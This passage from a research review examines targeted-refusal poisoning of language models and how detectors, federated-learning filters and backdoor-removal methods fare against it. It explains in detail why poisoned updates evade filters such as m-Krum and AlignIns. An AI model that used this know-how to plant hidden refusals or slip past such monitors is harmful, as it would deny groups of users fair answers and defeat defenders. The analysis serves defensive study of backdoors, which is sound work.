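The two groups differed in subject as well as in whether the model refused. A clean model presumably represents questions about the Democratic Party differently from questions about cooking, so the same calculation would find a direction in the clean model too, one that reflects the topic and has nothing to do with refusal. Running the clean model on the same 200 prompts would have separated these two effects, as would checking whether the poisoned model started answering once the direction was removed.

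How a defender could detect the poison also depends on whether the direction is really new. If a poisoned model refuses prompts about Democrats using the same direction it uses to refuse requests about bomb-making, a defender could measure that direction in advance and look for harmless prompts that activate it. If the poison adds a separate direction, this would not work, but the defender could look for the extra direction instead. Al Mamun and colleagues report no comparison between the two directions.

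Even a genuine refusal direction of this kind would be of little use for finding an attack. Calculating it requires questions that the model refuses, and a defender who has those questions can see the refusals by reading the replies.

### Ten adapters that passed as clean

PEFTGuard, the classifier that examines an adapter's weights, did no better. Al Mamun and colleagues tested it on ten SAI adapters for Llama-2-7B, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 12%. It classified all ten as clean, even though they had added SAI adapters with other refusal topics to its training data. It classified every adapter poisoned in a more conventional way as malicious.

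Ten adapters is a small sample, so a detector that catches 26% of such adapters would still miss all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result rules out a good detector but not one that catches a quarter of SAI adapters. The adapters with the least poison may also not have been very harmful. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a training set of 10,000 examples contains about ten poisoned ones, which may teach the model to refuse a narrow topic but are unlikely to teach it to refuse men in general.

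The detector's paper, *PEFTGuard* (2024), may explain these uniform results. It reports that the detector was at least 98% accurate when trained and tested on the same kind of attack. When the detector was trained on one attack against a news classifier and tested on another, its accuracy fell to between 50% and 64% in eleven of the twelve combinations. All four attacks used inserted words or sentences, or a distinctive grammar or style, so they were more like each other than any of them is like a targeted refusal.

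In those eleven combinations, however, AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks adapters, while accuracy also depends on the threshold that separates clean from malicious. The detector often scored malicious adapters higher than clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. In four of the six combinations where accuracy was exactly 50%, AUROC was above 0.7. The same could have happened with SAI. If the ten adapters all scored below the threshold but above every clean adapter, a different threshold would have caught them. Al Mamun and colleagues report only the verdicts, so we can't tell.

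PEFTGuard generalised much better when trained on a wider range of attacks. After training on three of the four attacks, with a method that combined several classifiers, it was 90% to 95% accurate on the fourth. The training data for the SAI test included some SAI adapters, but Al Mamun and colleagues do not say how many. Their main experiments had only four targets, so the classifier may have been trained on very few refusal topics. If there were only a dozen SAI adapters among hundreds of others, they might have had little influence on the classifier.

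The classifier can also react to how an adapter was trained. *PEFTGuard* tested a classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters against a variant called AdaLoRA and reported an AUROC of zero. The change in training method alone had made the classifier rank every clean adapter as more suspicious than every malicious one. A test on SAI therefore needs matched controls, trained on the same ordinary and safety data but without the poison. The SAI test reports no result for such adapters, so it gives no false positive rate.

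### Further training on harmless data

A defender who can't detect the poison may still be able to weaken it. Fine-tuning on cricket questions cut targeted refusal rates from about 90% to between 19% and 27%. This removed more than two-thirds of the refusals, even though the training had nothing to do with politics, gender or any of the other targets. Al Mamun and colleagues nonetheless present the result as a sign that the attack is robust, and a chatbot that refuses a fifth of one group's questions is certainly still biased.

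The safety score stayed between 85 and 96 out of 100 throughout, and the helpfulness score barely moved. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens proper refusals too, so it is surprising that the poisoned ones faded so much faster. The model may have learned the poisoned refusals less thoroughly, or the cricket data may have included some safety examples. If the difference is real, a defender might detect poisoning by briefly fine-tuning a suspect model on unrelated data and looking for harmless questions that it refused before and answers afterwards. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would require a set of questions broad enough to include the targeted topic.

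Repairs have worked better on phrase-triggered backdoors. *PEFTGuard* describes a backdoored film-review classifier, built on Llama-2-7B, whose trigger always worked. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean reviews cut the trigger's success rate to 10% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 97% to 94%. When the adapter's weights were also mixed with those of the original model, the success rate fell to 7% and accuracy was 96%. A third method, based on preference data, removed the backdoor completely but reduced accuracy to 65%.

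The clean reviews were examples of the task that the backdoor had corrupted, so the comparison does not show that topics are harder to repair than phrases. The equivalent for SAI would be fine-tuning on good answers to questions about political parties and social groups. Al Mamun and colleagues did not test that, although their attack shows how quickly a model learns from paired examples about neighbouring topics.

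### Poison from a participant in federated learning

In federated learning, the defender runs the server and never sees the participants' data. In each round, the server sends the current model to the participants, who are called clients, and averages the changes in the weights that they return. If θₜ is the model in round t and Δᵢ is the change from client i, then with n equally weighted clients

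θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Al Mamun and colleagues simulated ten clients fine-tuning adapters for Llama-2-7B over 30 rounds. Each honest client had 500 ordinary examples, including about 15 for safety training. A malicious client had 500 examples designed to teach the model to refuse one topic while answering similar questions about others.

Averaging offered little protection, even though each malicious client controlled only a tenth of the update. Honest clients can only undo the attack if their data covers the same topic, and few of the 500 general instructions each one held are likely to concern the Democratic Party. The malicious clients therefore pushed the model in one direction every round with little opposition. With two malicious clients out of ten and no defence, the finished model refused 95% of questions about the party. It refused 98% when the malicious clients also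 tampered with their training procedure.

### How a server filters updates

Al Mamun and colleagues tested four server-side defences. The oldest, m-Krum (Multi-Krum), keeps the updates that are closest to the others. In the simplified example below, which uses invented numbers, each of five clients sends a single number, and the server scores each one by adding up its squared distances from the other four. The server then averages the three updates with the lowest scores.

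| Client | Update when the attack is conspicuous | Score | Update when the attack is inconspicuous | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | 1 | 459 | 1 | 114 |
| Honest B | 4 | 294 | 4 | 39 |
| Honest C | 6 | 234 | 6 | 39 |
| Honest D | 9 | 219 | 9 | 114 |
| Malicious | 20 | 934 | 5 | 34 |

In the conspicuous attack, the malicious update has by far the highest score, and the server discards it along with honest client A's update. In the inconspicuous attack, the malicious update has the lowest score because it lies in the middle of the updates. The server keeps it and discards two honest clients' updates, so the attacker's share of the average rises from a fifth to a third.

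The other three defences look for subtler differences:

- *FreqFed* (2023) treats the weights in each update as a signal and converts them into frequencies, much as audio software does with sound. The server groups the updates by their low-frequency components and keeps the largest group.
- Mesas, from *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023), measures six properties of each update and applies statistical tests to all of them. It removes the suspicious updates and starts again with the remainder, until no test finds anything significant. The idea is that an attacker can't make all six properties look normal at once.
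- AlignIns, from Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, ignores the size of an update at first and looks at its direction. It measures the angle between each update and the current model, and checks whether the largest changes in the update have the same signs, positive or negative, as those of most other clients.

This table shows the share of questions the finished model refused. The questions about other topics are the same questions with a different subject, such as another party.

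| Defence | Poisoned data: Democrats | Poisoned data: other topics | Poisoned data and training: Democrats | Poisoned data and training: other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 13% | 98% | 2% |
| m-Krum | 92% | 11% | 96% | 2% |
| FreqFed | 94% | 10% | 97% | 3% |
| Mesas | 93% | 8.5% | 96% | 5% |
| AlignIns | 91% | 7% | 94% | 4% |

None of the defences lowered the rate of targeted refusals by more than four percentage points, and a drop that small could be due to chance in a test of this size. These figures describe only the finished model. Al Mamun and colleagues do not report how often each defence excluded the two malicious clients or the honest ones. A filter that excluded the malicious clients in half of the rounds might produce similar results, because the remaining rounds could be enough to teach the model the refusal.

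The columns for other topics show that when the malicious clients only poisoned their data, the finished model also refused 7% to 13% of questions on those topics, compared with about 2% for the centrally trained models. Somebody who asked it a hundred ordinary political questions would probably notice the excess refusals, even without suspecting that it was targeting Democrats. The clients that tampered with their training largely avoided this side effect, but that requires control over the training procedure as well as the data.

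### Updates that look too normal

To find out why m-Krum failed, Al Mamun and colleagues measured how far each client's adapter had moved from the previous round's shared model. The SAI adapters had moved less than the honest ones, and less than those of clients trying to remove the model's safety training. A filter that only removes distant updates would therefore be more likely to discard an honest client's adapter than an SAI adapter.

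Small updates also have a geometric advantage under m-Krum. If the honest updates all have length d and point in unrelated directions, the squared distance between any two of them is about 2d², while the squared distance from a very small update to any of them is only about d². Honest updates usually point in partly similar directions, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

The paper explains the small malicious updates with the theoretical argument that a refusal requires less change than a new kind of answer. Similarity among the malicious examples could also explain them. The shared model soon learns to refuse the topic, so in later rounds a malicious client's data changes it little, while an honest client's 500 varied instructions still change it more. If so, the malicious updates should be large in the first few rounds and then shrink. A client with equally repetitive but harmless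 data would be a useful matched control, and it should produce small updates too.

A server could flag updates that are unusually close to the previous model as well as those that are unusually far from it. This might wrongly flag honest clients that have little data or data that the model already handles well.

AlignIns already checks both sides, though for direction and not distance. It converts each of its two measurements, x, into a score,

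score = (x − median) / standard deviation

and discards a client if either score is too far from zero in either direction. Closeness to the previous model is therefore not enough to explain why it missed SAI. The direction of the malicious updates must have been fairly normal too, or the cut-off was too lenient. With ten clients, the second possibility is a real concern. If eight clients have the same value and two malicious ones share a different value, the malicious clients score exactly 2.5 however extreme they are, because they also increase the standard deviation. A server that discards only scores above 3 would never remove them.

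Mesas probably has a similar difficulty, since each of its tests uses only ten values. A federation with hundreds of clients would give these methods more values to compare, and an attacker would need to control dozens of clients to have the same share.

### Are refusals really harder to filter?

Al Mamun and colleagues say that existing federated defences catch phrase-triggered attacks and attacks on safety training, but not SAI. They cite other research for the claim about the first two and give no comparable figures from their own set-up. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), who introduced the attack on safety training in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, found that existing defences did little against it. Like Al Mamun and colleagues, they trained adapters for Llama-2-7B with ten clients. Three of the clients taught the model to answer harmful requests.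 In one experiment, the attack reduced the model's safety score from 66 to 26 out of 100. They tried six defences, including Krum, and the best raised the score only to 28.

Their explanation is that a client teaching a model to answer harmful questions trains it to give direct, detailed replies, as honest clients do, so the updates look alike. The explanation for SAI is nearly the opposite, that a client teaching refusals resembles honest clients doing safety training. Both are plausible, and together they suggest that these filters are bad at distinguishing kinds of instruction data, whatever the attacker wants.

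The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Ye and colleagues' server used only three randomly chosen clients in each round. In about 18% of rounds, at least two of those three would have been malicious, and no method that relies on a majority of clients being honest can work in such a round. Even so, their results make it hard to attribute m-Krum's failure to some special property of refusals.

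They also found a repair that does not require identifying the malicious clients. After the last round, the server fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples of ordinary answers and proper refusals, which another language model had written. This raised the safety score from 26 to 84. Against SAI, the server would need examples of good answers on many subjects an attacker might choose, and it might have to guess the topic fairly closely. Examples that only teach the model to refuse harmful requests would probably not help.

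### The missing replications

All of the SAI results come from one research group. The detection tests used one older model, Llama-2-7B, and at most a handful of topics. The tests of the activation classifier and the federated defences each covered one topic. Newer models may represent topics and refusals differently, and detectors designed since then may do better. No other group appears to have published a replication or a reply.

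The closest independent study, *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026), concerns opinions rather than refusals. It reports more than 1,000 evaluations of models trained to speak well or badly of a chosen topic. Some of the attacks used a trigger phrase, while others, like SAI, depended only on the prompt's topic. The study assumed that the attacker had built the model and could poison as much of the data as they liked. Topic-based attacks were generally better at producing negative answers, and both kinds had trouble producing positive ones.

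Das and colleagues expected topic-based attacks to be harder to remove because a topic might affect the model's internal workings more widely than a single phrase. They tried two defences that require no knowledge of the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer, and CleanGen replaces suspicious words in the reply with those of a trusted reference model. Both reduced the bias from phrase-based and topic-based attacks, but each either made the model much less capable or needed a lot of computing power.

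The CROW result is more encouraging than the SAI results, but it concerns removing backdoors, not detecting them, and it may not carry over to refusals. CROW relies on backdoored prompts causing abnormal jumps between layers, which it smooths out. If a poisoned model refuses a question about Democrats the same way it refuses a request for explosives, there may be no abnormal jump to smooth out.

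## Experiments on refusals switched on by a hidden phrase

Unlike a conventional backdoor, SAI makes the poisoned model refuse instead of doing something conspicuous, and its trigger is a topic instead of a hidden phrase. Either difference could explain why defences missed it. Several research groups have trained models to refuse whenever a prompt contains a hidden phrase, which changes the reply but keeps the conventional trigger. If defences also failed on these models, refusals themselves would probably be hard to defend against. Some defences worked well on them, so the lack of a hidden phrase is a more likely explanation, although the full results are more mixed than the headline figures.

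Most of these experiments test whether a defence removes a backdoor, not whether it detects one. They usually measure attack success, which is how often a prompt containing the hidden phrase gets the reply the attacker wanted.

### Six defences on one model

Li and colleagues trained versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse in response to five triggers, built from a made-up word and two short phrases. They then applied six defences, none of which requires knowledge of the trigger. Four were fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, pruning the less important weights, storing the weights less precisely (quantisation), and raising the temperature to make the model's choice of words more random. The other two were CleanGen and CROW, which Das and colleagues later used on biased models.

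Li and colleagues repeated the tests on jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests. The table gives average attack success over the five triggers.

| Defence | Refusal backdoors | Jailbreak backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Fine-tuning | 38% | 84% |
| Quantisation | 82% | 83% |
| Pruning | 27% | 86% |
| Higher temperature | 18% | 84% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42% |
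| CROW | 4.7% | 86% |

The 84% jailbreak success rate above comes from the benchmark's main jailbreak results. Its defence table gives 96% before any defence, but the five figures behind that average are identical to the benchmark's results for a different backdoor that makes the model misclassify sentiment. With 84% as the baseline, only CleanGen had any real effect on jailbreaks, while every defence except quantisation greatly reduced refusals.

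Li and colleagues think refusals were easier to remove because the model had learned one fixed sentence, whereas replies to harmful requests vary. If so, the result may not carry over to a model that gives a different excuse each time. The choice of clean data could also explain the difference, because fine-tuning on ordinary instructions teaches a model to answer, which counteracts a refusal backdoor but doesn't discourage compliance with harmful requests.

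Two of the successes should be treated with some caution. A temperature of 3 worked best against refusals, but it normally makes text nearly incoherent, and incoherent text doesn't count as a refusal. Li and colleagues checked quality with perplexity, but the scores for this defence are identical to those with no defence, so the scores probably measure the unchanged weights rather than the replies.

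The CleanGen figure is also odd. With 200 test prompts, the lowest possible rate above zero is 0.5%, but the reported rates for individual triggers range from 0.03% to 0.13%. Unless Li and colleagues averaged many runs, these may be proportions printed as percentages. In that case, CleanGen failed to remove about 9% of the refusals.

They also tried detection, by asking GPT-4 to judge whether a prompt contained a trigger. It struggled with the refusal backdoors.

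### How CROW works on refusals

CROW smooths out the jumps that a trigger causes between a model's layers. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, measure a jump by comparing the activations h at neighbouring layers:

inconsistency at layer l = 1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)

The value is zero if both sets of activations point in the same direction. Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, CROW slightly disturbs the model's representation of clean prompts in the way that most increases the inconsistency. It then fine-tunes the model to keep the layers consistent despite the disturbance, while still predicting the clean answers. This takes 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one processor.

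Min and colleagues used the same five triggers on three models. They compared refusals with "sentiment steering", which in practice meant opening the reply with a fixed insult. These are average rates of attack success:

| Model | Planted reply | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantisation | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84% | 66% | 63% | 40% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Insult | 33% | 10% | 15% | 16% | 0.5% |
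| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 90% | 63% | 67% | 66% | 7.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | Insult | 57% | 30% | 54% | 52% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85% | 78% | 58% | 83% | 1.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Insult | 53% | 43% | 18% | 56% | 1.8% |

The paper prints the starting rate for refusals in Llama-2-7B as 92%, but its five figures average 84%.

CROW removed most of the refusals on every model, though 25% remained in Llama-2-13B when the trigger had three parts. It also seems to have left ordinary safety training in place. Min and colleagues applied it to a clean Llama-2-7B at the strength they had used against refusals, and attacks with adversarial text succeeded 29% of the time, down from 63%. A defence that simply taught the model to stop refusing would have raised that rate. Helpfulness scores fell slightly, for example from 5.2 to 4.5 out of 10 on Mistral-7B.

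The results for the simpler defences vary much more between the two papers. The papers share two authors and report the same refusal rate for each trigger on Llama-2-7B before any defence, so the two groups probably used the same poisoned models. After quantisation, the models still refused 82% of triggered prompts in one paper and 40% in the other. After pruning, they refused 27% and 63% respectively, perhaps because the groups used different methods to choose which weights to remove. A single figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how well one of these defences handles refusals.

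CleanGen's results differ even more between insults and refusals. It replaces a token only if the suspect model assigns it a much higher probability than the reference model does. In Min and colleagues' tests, no insults remained, but between 11% and 67% of triggered prompts still produced refusals, depending on the trigger.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the reference model gives each of the first three tokens of an apology a probability of 1 in 8, while the poisoned model is nearly certain of each. The three tokens together are then about 512 times as likely in the poisoned model, but no single token is more than eight times as likely. A token-by-token comparison can therefore miss a refusal that a comparison of whole replies would catch. The token-by-token comparison is more likely to catch an insult, which probably contains at least one token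 that the reference model would almost never produce at that point.

### Refusals compared with insults

The averages in the table suggest that refusals are harder to remove than insults. Fine-tuning left between 70% and 92% of the original refusal rate, depending on the model, but only 31% to 80% of the original insult rate. However, the refusal backdoors also worked better before fine-tuning, and any behaviour is probably harder to remove when the model has learned it well.

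The results are more mixed when backdoors of similar strength are compared. On Mistral-7B, the made-up word triggered insults and refusals at the same rate, 92%. Fine-tuning raised the rate for insults to 99% and left refusals at 92%, while pruning lowered insults to 72% and also left refusals at 92%. On Llama-2-13B, a phrase at the start of the prompt triggered insults 82% of the time and refusals 91% of the time. Fine-tuning reduced these rates to 52% and 1%. Results this inconsistent give little sign that simple defences always do worse on refusals.

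CROW gives a clearer sign of a difference. Min and colleagues doubled the weight on consistency for refusals, to overcome what they describe as the model's strong refusal bias. They also tested two weakened versions of CROW on Llama-2-7B. One had no disturbance, and the other enforced consistency only on the representation of the prompt before the first layer. With the made-up word as the trigger, attack success was:

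| Version | Insults | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 95% |
| Full CROW | 0.5% | 20% |
| Without the disturbance | 1.6% | 49% |
| Before the first layer only | 2.6% | 98% |

The refusal backdoor started stronger here too, but that can hardly explain a gap between 2.6% and 98%. The refusals may have caused a smaller or less typical jump, which would fit Al Mamun and colleagues' argument about small traces. A strong enough version of the defence still dealt with most of them, so they were detectable even if their trace was small.

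The jumps may depend on the phrase. Min and colleagues found that the largest difference between triggered and clean prompts usually appears between the input and the first layer. This is very early in the model's processing, so the jump is more likely a reaction to the trigger word than a sign of the coming refusal. An unpoisoned model showed little disruption on the same prompts, so poisoning must have changed how the model processes that word. A question about the Democratic Party's school policy contains no trigger word, so its early activations may look normal even if the model then refuses.

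### Features that different backdoors share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether backdoors with different triggers and goals have something in common inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of numbers, mostly zeros. Each position in the list is a feature, which often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a subject or a writing style. The list for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model has about 65,000 features.

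To find the features a backdoor affects, they ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and calculated the average change in each feature i:

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

Since both models received the same text, a large change in a feature must come from the poisoning. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it print a fixed sinister message, and one locked the model unless the user gave a password. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of these backdoors.

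They then tested the five features on backdoors they had not used to find them, including one that made the model refuse harmless requests containing trigger words. Each feature has a direction dᵢ in the model's activations, so they could suppress or amplify it by changing the activations h to

h′ = h + αdᵢ

where a negative α suppresses the feature and a positive one amplifies it. The results for the refusal backdoor were:

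| Feature | Reduction in attack success when suppressed | Clean prompts refused when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| F25828 | 100% | 39% |
| F40485 | 68% | 5% |
| F33881 | 44% | 11% |
| F59906 | 30% | 3% |
| F3459 | 0% | 1% |

Suppressing feature F25828 removed the refusals completely, even though nobody had chosen it with this backdoor in mind. The feature probably does more than produce refusals, because suppressing it also cut the success of the jailbreak backdoor by 89%, whereas a model that had only lost its ability to refuse would comply more often. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared features as switching the model into whatever mode the attacker has trained.

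This is the best evidence that a refusal backdoor can use the same internal mechanisms as more conspicuous backdoors, but it has limitations. The backdoors used to find the features included a similar one, the password lock, which also taught the model to refuse. Suppressing a feature too strongly can garble the output, and garbled text would count as a successful repair. A defender would also not know which of the five features to suppress, and suppressing them reduced the refusals by only about half on average.

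### Detecting the phrase from those features

Mahmoud and colleagues also built a detector for each of six models by training a small classifier to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones, using ten features taken from the jailbreak backdoor alone. They then applied each detector to the other backdoors without retraining. Every test set contained 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed.

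The researchers tried two types of classifier. For each model, this table shows results for the type with the better average, and that average includes the jailbreak backdoor.

| Model | Average AUROC over all backdoors | AUROC on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.29 |

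On four of the six models, refusal backdoors were easier to detect than the average backdoor. These models are much newer than those in the SAI tests, and the classifier was trained without refusal backdoors, so some methods that read activations can probably detect them. However, an AUROC of 0.8 is too low for routine use because it would usually produce many false alarms if few prompts were triggered.

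The Llama result is worse than guessing, so the classifier tended to rank clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. The jailbreak data may be responsible. In that data, a harmful prompt gets an answer with the trigger and a refusal without it, so a classifier could learn to treat signs of refusal as signs of a clean prompt. When a backdoor's trigger causes refusals instead, the classifier would then mistake triggered prompts for clean ones. The other type of classifier scored 0.50 on Llama, which is no better than chance.

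This test would have to change for a targeted refusal, which has no phrase to remove. The closest clean prompt would be the same question about another party. A useful detector would also have to give a low score to a proper refusal about explosives and a high score to a refusal about school policy. The refusal test had no harmful requests among its clean prompts, so its results don't show whether this detector could do that.

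### Where removal meets ordinary safety

The same features can serve as a defence during training. In concept ablation fine-tuning, the developer blocks selected directions while the model learns, so that new behaviour is less likely to depend on them. Mahmoud and colleagues used this method to block the shared features while training on poisoned data. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 95% to 3%, and the fixed-message backdoor's from 100% to 0%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

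Refusal backdoors were harder to suppress this way. Mahmoud and colleagues think this is because refusal overlaps with ordinary safety and instruction-following, so the poison can reuse mechanisms the model already has. That would also explain why suppressing one feature worked so well in a finished model but blocking the shared features during training did not, since training could still use other routes to refusal that a chat model already has.

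Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found a similar overlap for a backdoor that changed the tone of replies. When they removed the direction associated with that backdoor, the model also became more willing to give harmful answers. Their method, NEEDLE, tries to avoid this by protecting four directions involved in refusal. If b is the backdoor direction and u is the part of b that lies outside the protected directions, the method changes a weight matrix W to

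W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The new matrix's output has no component along b, and its components along the protected refusal directions are unchanged. The size of the change is proportional to 1/‖u‖, so it grows as b moves closer to those directions. If b lies in their span, u is zero and the formula breaks down, because no edit can both remove the backdoor and leave refusals untouched. A targeted refusal may be close to this case if it works by sending harmless questions through the model's normal refusal process.

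NEEDLE also requires the defender to know the trigger, and a defender who knew the refused topic could instead train the model on good answers about it.

### Planting one backdoor to remove another

If backdoors share internal mechanisms, a defender who plants a backdoor and then removes it might also disable an unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on jailbreak backdoors. The researchers first compared how different triggers changed a model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, and usually 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as an inserted word and a literary style.

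They then planted a dummy backdoor in models that already contained an unknown one, and trained the models to behave properly when the dummy trigger appeared. This took less than nine minutes on one processor. On Llama-3.1-8B, the unknown backdoor's success rate fell from 84% to 1% when its trigger was an inserted string, and from 93% to 7% when its trigger was a writing style. With CROW, the same two backdoors still had success rates of 76% and 91%, which is consistent with CROW's failure on jailbreaks in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

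Iwahana and colleagues also tested backdoors that produce insults or wrong answers to mathematics problems, but none that produce refusals. The defence depends on the dummy having the same goal as the unknown backdoor. With a dummy that produced insults, jailbreak success fell only from 80% to 62% on Llama-3.1-8B and stayed above 80% on Mistral-7B. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern across six models, where removing one backdoor weakened others that changed the model's activations in similar ways.

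Knowing the goal may not be hard when the attack targets refusals. A defender who suspects that a model wrongly refuses something, without knowing what, could plant a refusal of some harmless subject and then train the model to answer again. But all the unknown triggers in these experiments were inserted strings, styles or sentence structures, so there is no evidence yet that the repair would remove the refusal of a topic. It could also weaken proper refusals, because the last step would train the model to answer more. The jailbreak version doesn't carry this safety risk, because its last step trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

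### Replacing the phrase with a topic

A few experiments changed the trigger instead of the reply. Min and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data to train a model to speak negatively of Joe Biden whenever he was mentioned. CROW reduced the share of negative replies from 38% to 0.6%. In another attack triggered by a natural name or subject, CROW reduced the success rate from 89% to 3.5%.

Das and colleagues compared phrase-triggered and topic-triggered attacks more directly, using prompts about the same subject for both and adding the trigger in the phrase version. CROW and CleanGen weakened both kinds of attack, but greatly reduced the model's ability or required much more computing, whereas Min and colleagues had reported that CROW caused little loss of ability. Part of the difference may come from the poisoning rate, since Das and colleagues assumed an attacker who could poison all of the data.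 They also measured ability with a multiple-choice knowledge test, while Min and colleagues scored written answers.

CROW has therefore worked on refusals triggered by a phrase and on opinions triggered by a topic. Nobody appears to have tried it on refusals triggered by a topic. The existing results are a good reason to try, but they don't guarantee that CROW would work, because a targeted refusal involves neither the unusual prompts of the refusal attacks nor the unusual output of the opinion attack.

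Researchers have used only one of these defences, fine-tuning on harmless data, on both topic-triggered and phrase-triggered refusals. It cut SAI's topic-triggered refusals from about 90% to between 19% and 27%. Phrase-triggered refusals in Llama-2-7B fell from 84% to 38% in one paper and 66% in the other. The comparison is rough because the SAI test used ten times as many examples, but it gives no sign that topic-triggered refusals are harder to remove.

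Detection may work differently. The activation classifier that missed at least 87% of SAI's refusals had recognised trigger phrases almost perfectly, though its training had not covered the topic. Mahmoud and colleagues also found one backdoor that their shared features did not respond strongly to or reliably stop. It came from training a model to associate dates in a certain year with one country, after which the model favoured that country even in answers to unrelated questions. Only two features controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to that country and its language.

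A model that refuses questions about Democrats might likewise depend on features that represent the party, and a clean model would use the same features when discussing it. A detector would then have to identify the connection between those features and refusal, which would be difficult without asking the model about Democrats.

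## Experiments that compare models or search for triggers

A tester can expose a targeted refusal with a few questions, but only after guessing the topic. Two kinds of method might help identify it. Model comparison looks for what fine-tuning changed in a suspect model, and trigger search looks for inputs that set off hidden behaviour. Nobody appears to have tried either on a model trained to refuse a topic. The models in the published experiments had learned other behaviours, such as criticising someone, bringing up whales or complying with harmful requests, so the results can only suggest how well the methods would find a refused topic.

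### How model comparison works

The auditor needs the suspect model and its base model as a reference, but no training data or examples of the hidden behaviour. This is realistic for a downloaded adapter, which only works with a known base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues put the published methods into a common form with three steps: take the difference between the two models, extract a few main directions from it, and turn each direction into a ranked list of words.

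The difference can be in the models' weights, in their activations on ordinary text or in their output probabilities. For a weight matrix it is

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple changes, from the strongest to the weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the matrix's input, each u is the direction the suspect adds to its activations when that pattern is present, and each σ is the strength of that change. If σ₁ is 3 and an input matches v₁ with strength 2, the suspect adds 6u₁ to what the base model would have produced. An adapter with an inner dimension of 8 makes at most eight such changes to each matrix, so an auditor could inspect all of them.

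The last step applies the model's output matrix to u. This matrix normally converts the model's final activations into a score for every token, so applying it to u gives a ranked list of tokens. If fine-tuning taught the model to talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. This method, called the logit lens, ignores how the later layers would have changed u. The J-lens, a 2026 refinement, first multiplies u by a matrix that estimates the later layers' average effect on ordinary text. The J++-lens uses a less noisy version of this estimate.

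### Changes in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the directions to monitor prompts and don't convert them into words. They take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations on ordinary chats. The monitor flags any new input that falls outside these ranges. If inputs arrive in random order, the latest of n has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about

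2t/n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

The monitor was tested on nine set-ups with backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. In eight of them it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered replies, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary chats.

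Zhong and Raghunathan's tests on "unlearning" are closer to targeted refusals, because the model's behaviour depends on the subject of a prompt rather than on a phrase. Other researchers had trained one model to forget Harry Potter, another to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, and a third to stop producing harmful content. The monitor flagged 91% of replies on Harry Potter, 36% on the hazardous knowledge and 95% on harmful content, with false positive rates below 2%. However, Zhong and Raghunathan had removed these subjects from the ordinary chats beforehand. Real traffic probably includes many questions about a major political party, in which case the normal ranges would cover them.

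In that case an auditor could read the chats at the two ends of each range. For the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, many of those chats were about Harry Potter. A refused topic might turn up in the same way if some users had asked about it.

A change can be detected even when the poisoning rate is low. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, and had a language model summarise the chats at the extremes of each direction. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up 0.10% to 0.13% of the fine-tuning data they sampled, yet three directions were about these prompts. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7%, but no summary mentioned politics. Their explanation is that training data can be present without changing behaviour much. This is a mild reason for optimism about detecting targeted refusals, because a successful one does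 change behaviour.

### Changes in activations and outputs

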